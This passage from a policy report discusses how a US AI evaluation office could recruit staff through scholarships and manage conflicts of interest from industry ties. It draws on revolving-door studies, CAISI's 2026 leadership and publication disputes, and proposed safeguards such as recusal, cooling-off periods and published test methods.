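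Automatic release would protect students even when the guarantee fails. At present NSF can cancel a debt only for death, permanent disability or extreme hardship. Between 2018 and 2025 it released seven people fully and 11 partially, and three requests were pending. Releasing all 410 graduates who were looking for work in October 2025 would have meant giving up at most

410 × $132,000 ≈ $54 million

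in repayments, before interest. The true cost would be lower, because many of them will find qualifying jobs and some of the others could never repay in full. Release should come only after an extension, or government would lose graduates whom it might have hired a few months later.

Relaxing the 20% limit on placements with states, research centres and similar employers was a sensible response in 2026, because it lets graduates keep using their skills for the public. But it only helps if these employers are hiring, and students said state and local cyber jobs were just as scarce. National laboratories are more promising employers for evaluators than states, because few states test frontier models. Congress could also allow service at independent evaluators such as METR, which the current rules probably exclude.

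Matching the number of students admitted to the number of funded posts would prevent the problem rather than fix it afterwards. Kupor's guidance is a step in this direction because it required agencies to identify, by 30 September 2026, which technology posts they planned to fill through the scholarship. But these plans cover only one year, and a student who enrols now will graduate in two or three. Agencies would need to forecast at least that far ahead for each kind of job. CSET found that nobody knew the actual federal demand for doctoral graduates.

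The best combination is probably to base intake on cautious hiring forecasts, extend deadlines automatically during a hiring freeze, and cancel the debt of anyone who still has no job offer after a fixed period. The government would then have a strong incentive to forecast carefully, and students would know the worst outcome before they signed.

### How many graduates a small office can take

An office of 100 people who each stay four years hires about 25 people a year. If it met OPM's target of a third, about eight of them would be new graduates. CyberCorps enrols about 330 students a year, so one year's intake would fill the office's graduate posts for about 40 years.

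The American centre is even smaller. It has five or six openings a year, and perhaps two could go to beginners, but only if it lowered its entry requirements.

Random variation in departures would rarely stop the centre from keeping a promise of so few jobs. If each of its 22 staff had a one-in-four chance of leaving in a given year, fewer than two would leave in only about 1.5% of years. A hiring freeze or budget cut is the greater risk because it would stop the centre from replacing anyone.

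Sharing graduates among federal agencies solves the problem of scale but does little to protect them against a government-wide hiring freeze. In 2025 NASA, the health department and the Defense Department all stopped hiring at about the same time. A scholarship that includes evaluation should therefore also place graduates with employers that have other sources of money, such as universities and independent evaluators. An evaluation office could sponsor a handful of students itself and recruit others after they had gained experience elsewhere.

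## Whether staff with industry ties can judge impartially

People who understand frontier AI often learned about it at the companies whose models an evaluation office tests. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, once led model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Such people may still own shares in a former employer and could return to it for two or three times their government salary.

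An office that refused to hire people with industry ties would avoid their conflicts of interest, but it would lose many of the people best able to notice when a company's explanation is wrong. Other agencies face the same dilemma. Economists have found conflicting results when studying the "revolving door", the movement of people between an oversight body and the companies it oversees.

### Two theories of the revolving door

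According to the rent-seeking theory, officials go easy on companies that might later hire them. According to the human-capital theory, officials work harder because a record of tough, skilful work will get them a better job. Much depends on whether employers want officials who have shown expertise or officials whose friends at an agency could help the employer influence it.

An AI evaluator could have an incentive either to test a company's model rigorously or to go easy on it. A red-team specialist who gets past OpenAI's safeguards in an afternoon has shown OpenAI a skill that it pays well for. A manager who softens a report on OpenAI's model may be hoping for a different kind of job there.

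Officials can favour companies without making a secret deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials can see how companies treated their predecessors and act accordingly. Ordinary anti-corruption measures, such as whistleblower protection, work poorly in such cases because there is no agreement to expose.

### Patent examiners favoured their future employers

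The strongest evidence for rent-seeking comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many of its examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners, so it could compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

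Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 out of 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 if they came from a future employer. These patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners had simply joined firms whose work they already admired by looking at other firms that an examiner might have hoped to join. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the examiner's eventual employer. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the agency did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. These results are hard to explain unless examiners were partly influenced by the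 hope of a job.

### Securities lawyers did not

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence for the human-capital theory. The researchers traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% left for private law firms. The researchers measured a lawyer's toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive.

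SEC lawyers who left for law firms had won higher damages in cases that produced any, but were otherwise no different from their colleagues. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of SEC work, those who joined a firm with more SEC work than three-quarters of the other firms had won 28% more in damages, their cases were 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings, and they were 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive.

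deHaan and colleagues also found some signs of rent-seeking. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or who later joined firms with many former SEC staff. Connections may matter more to employers in both cases.

The study's main weakness is that it starts when the SEC files a case, so it could miss a lawyer who persuaded colleagues not to file one. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation began.

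The researchers also looked at lawyers who had worked for private law firms before joining the SEC, in a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs. These lawyers' case results were no softer or tougher than those of other lawyers. This is the closest evidence on whether government can safely hire from industry, but these lawyers came from firms that defend companies, not from the companies themselves.

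### Which result fits AI evaluation better?

AI evaluators, like patent examiners, may judge their own future employer. The SEC study shows that law firms hired tough prosecutors, but, as Tabakovic and Wollmann note, it does not show how those prosecutors treated the particular firms that hired them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so nearly every model an evaluator tests comes from a possible employer.

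In other ways AI evaluators have less room for favouritism than patent examiners had. The examiners' supervisors had little time to check their work and mostly approved it as a formality. AI evaluations are usually done by a team, and once a company releases the model, thousands of outsiders can look for faults the team missed. An evaluator who overlooks an obvious weakness risks public embarrassment within days of the release.

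Evaluators can be lenient in less visible ways, though. A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets, how much computing power the office uses and how good the scaffolding is. An evaluator could make a model look safer by stopping the tests early, without falsifying any result. Like the SEC's decisions not to file a case, this would be hard to detect from the published outcome.

Credit-rating analysts may be a closer comparison than either group, because they assess companies but have no legal power over them. Two studies that Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise found that analysts rated companies they later joined about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. In one of the studies, the analysts who moved were also more accurate overall. An evaluation office could face the same trade-off between skill and a small bias.

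People can also bring a company's outlook with them without expecting any reward. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) considered the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and shifted attention to the agency's leaders. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes the concern that these leaders may expose the agency to cultural biases. Someone who spent five years at an AI company may have adopted its assumptions about which dangers are serious, and selling their shares will not change those assumptions.

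None of these studies covers AI evaluators, so any conclusion is tentative. They give good reason to expect some favouritism where one person decides alone and nobody checks the decision, but not enough reason to exclude everyone who has worked for an AI company.

### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then removed him after four days. The Commerce Department said it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had refused it unrestricted use of its technology.

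Removing someone who had worked for a company the centre tests could prevent a conflict of interest, but officials did not defend the decision on those grounds. They could instead have barred Burns from work on Anthropic's models and required him to sell any shares. Christiano's presence at the centre also suggests that the administration objected to Anthropic in particular rather than to AI companies in general.

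Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited reports that the White House had forced out both men and asked the Commerce Department to explain. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held the role in November.

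The administration also restricted what the centre could publish. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

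Secrecy is reasonable for some findings, since a detailed report could show attackers which model to use and for what. Republican senator Budd (2026) accepted the need for the NSA's work but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on its results. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, was harsher and described the pause as censorship of a civilian agency.

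The centre never completely stopped publishing. In July it released a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and it later assessed GLM-5.3, also Chinese. In November it published draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But all the model assessments NIST lists from after the June instruction are of Chinese models. This partly reflects the centre's focus on foreign AI since 2025, but it leaves the public without official American findings about American companies' new models. Khanna complained that even the assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

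*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

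### Dependence on companies and dependence on politicians

An evaluator can be independent of AI companies but not of politicians, as the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models illustrates. In June 2026 the administration blocked access to both models after learning of a way round their safeguards. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA said the changes were not good enough, and that Anthropic made more before the models returned on 1 July (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

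If that account is right, the centre's staff were willing to contradict a leading company. But the administration was already hostile to Anthropic, so finding fault with its models carried little political risk. It would have been harder to tell the White House that a model from a company it disliked was safe, or that one from a company it favoured was dangerous. According to Transformer, the centre's findings seem to have had little effect on the original decision to block the models.

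Rules on shares and future jobs would not have prevented the pause in publication, and a director who is protected from dismissal can still hope for a job at Google. The two problems can also combine, because a company that cannot influence an evaluator may be able to influence the politician the evaluator works for.

Some political control is legitimate, because voters can hold ministers and presidents, but not a scientist at NIST, to account for national security. Politicians can reasonably choose which risks an office studies, which details stay secret and how to respond to its findings, but they should not decide what the findings are. UK AISI is also close to political leaders, and Leung advises the prime minister on AI while working for the institute. But the institute continued to publish results on American models, including its December report on OpenAI's.

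### The dispute over Biden's AI advisers

Republicans had made a similar complaint about industry influence on the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, a senior adviser there, had founded CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow academics. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

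In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI companies were using such assignments to shape policy from the inside. Buchanan had helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later supported. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

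The evidence of improper influence is weak. The government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so no donor was paying for his White House work. Anthropic wrote its letter supporting the chip restrictions in 2025, after Biden had left office. Shared opinions do not show that a funder dictated them, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

Cruz's concern is still relevant to evaluation offices, because a funder can influence policy by choosing whose careers to support. Disclosure would help. The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article arguing for a stronger CAISI.

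### Open recruitment from industry in Britain

UK AISI advertises its staff's industry experience. On its website, it presents Leung's time at OpenAI as an asset and says that Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, then its chief scientist and research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It also listed an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a chair who had been a technology investor. AISI recruits from universities and non-profits too.

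Staff ties to industry have not stopped UK AISI from finding faults. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the companies chose what to include and nobody knows what UK AISI missed. UK AISI also has far more staff than CAISI, which may explain some of the difference.

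Voluntary access is a more serious weakness. Even evaluators with no industry ties have a reason to avoid angering a company that could withhold its next model. Only a legal right of access, like the one the EU has introduced, would remove that pressure.

### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Protects against | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares | Financial interest in a company | High for people with valuable equity |
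| Recusal | Bias towards a former employer | Low for recruits, but the office loses some of their work |
| Cooling-off period | Favours for a future employer | Low if it limits contacts, high if it bans jobs |
| Mixed teams | One person's bias | Low, but takes staff time |
| Published methods | Hidden leniency and political interference | Probably none, since researchers like to publish |
| Statutory independence | Political interference | None, and may attract people |

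Selling shares removes the most obvious conflict but can be very expensive. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021, and by 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. If he added nothing later, his money at least quadrupled, since he could not have put in more than the whole round. At that rate, an employee who sold $250,000 of shares to join government would have missed a gain of $750,000.

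Recusal, which means staying out of matters involving a particular company, is easier for the recruit but puts more of the burden on the office. If CAISSI had 19 technical staff and five had come from OpenAI, 14 could test an OpenAI model. That would be manageable unless one of the five was the only biology specialist. Recusal also works better for past employers than future ones, because evaluators who had to avoid every company that might hire them would have almost nothing left to test.

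Some cooling-off periods are much stricter than others. Former senior SEC officials may not represent clients before the agency for a year after leaving, but they can still advise their new colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains. A similar rule for AI would stop a former evaluator from negotiating with the office on a company's behalf, and few recruits would mind.

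A year-long ban on working for any AI company would be much more costly. Suppose an evaluator left after two years and spent the next year earning the federal maximum of $197,200 instead of OpenAI's lowest advertised salary for safety evaluation, $380,000. Spread over the two years of government service, the loss would be

($380,000 − $197,200) ÷ 2 = $91,400 a year,

which is like a pay cut of almost half. Tabakovic and Wollmann were cautious about such bans despite their own results, because the prospect of a better job may attract talented people and make them work harder. deHaan and colleagues likewise expected that an SEC without a revolving door would have to pay more or accept weaker lawyers. An evaluation office could instead ask staff to declare any job talks at once and take them off that company's models.

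Mixed teams let an office use people's inside knowledge without relying on their judgement alone. Someone who used to work at OpenAI could suggest where its model might fail, while a colleague with no ties to the company decided how many attempts to make and when to stop. The colleague would have to check the work properly, which the patent supervisors did not do. Repeating a random tenth of tests would add roughly 10% to the testing time, which is reasonable for a large office but harder for one with 22 people.

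Publishing test methods lets outsiders check for leniency that a score alone may not reveal. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, once in ten attempts. It also gives the limit on how much text the model could process and notes that the network had no active defenders. Another laboratory could repeat the test with a higher limit to see whether the result changes. An evaluation office can keep dangerous details secret, provided that outside experts with security clearance can examine them.

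Publication also helps recruitment, because researchers who return to a university or company need work they can show. The restrictions on CAISI may therefore have made its jobs less attractive as well as its findings harder to check.

Statutory independence is the main protection against political pressure. Transformer argues that the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the bill to write the centre into law, would make it more stable, which would help to insulate it and attract talent. But a legal basis alone would not have kept Burns in his job or kept the reports public. Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term, limit the grounds for dismissal, and require the centre to publish its results or explain to a congressional committee why it could not.
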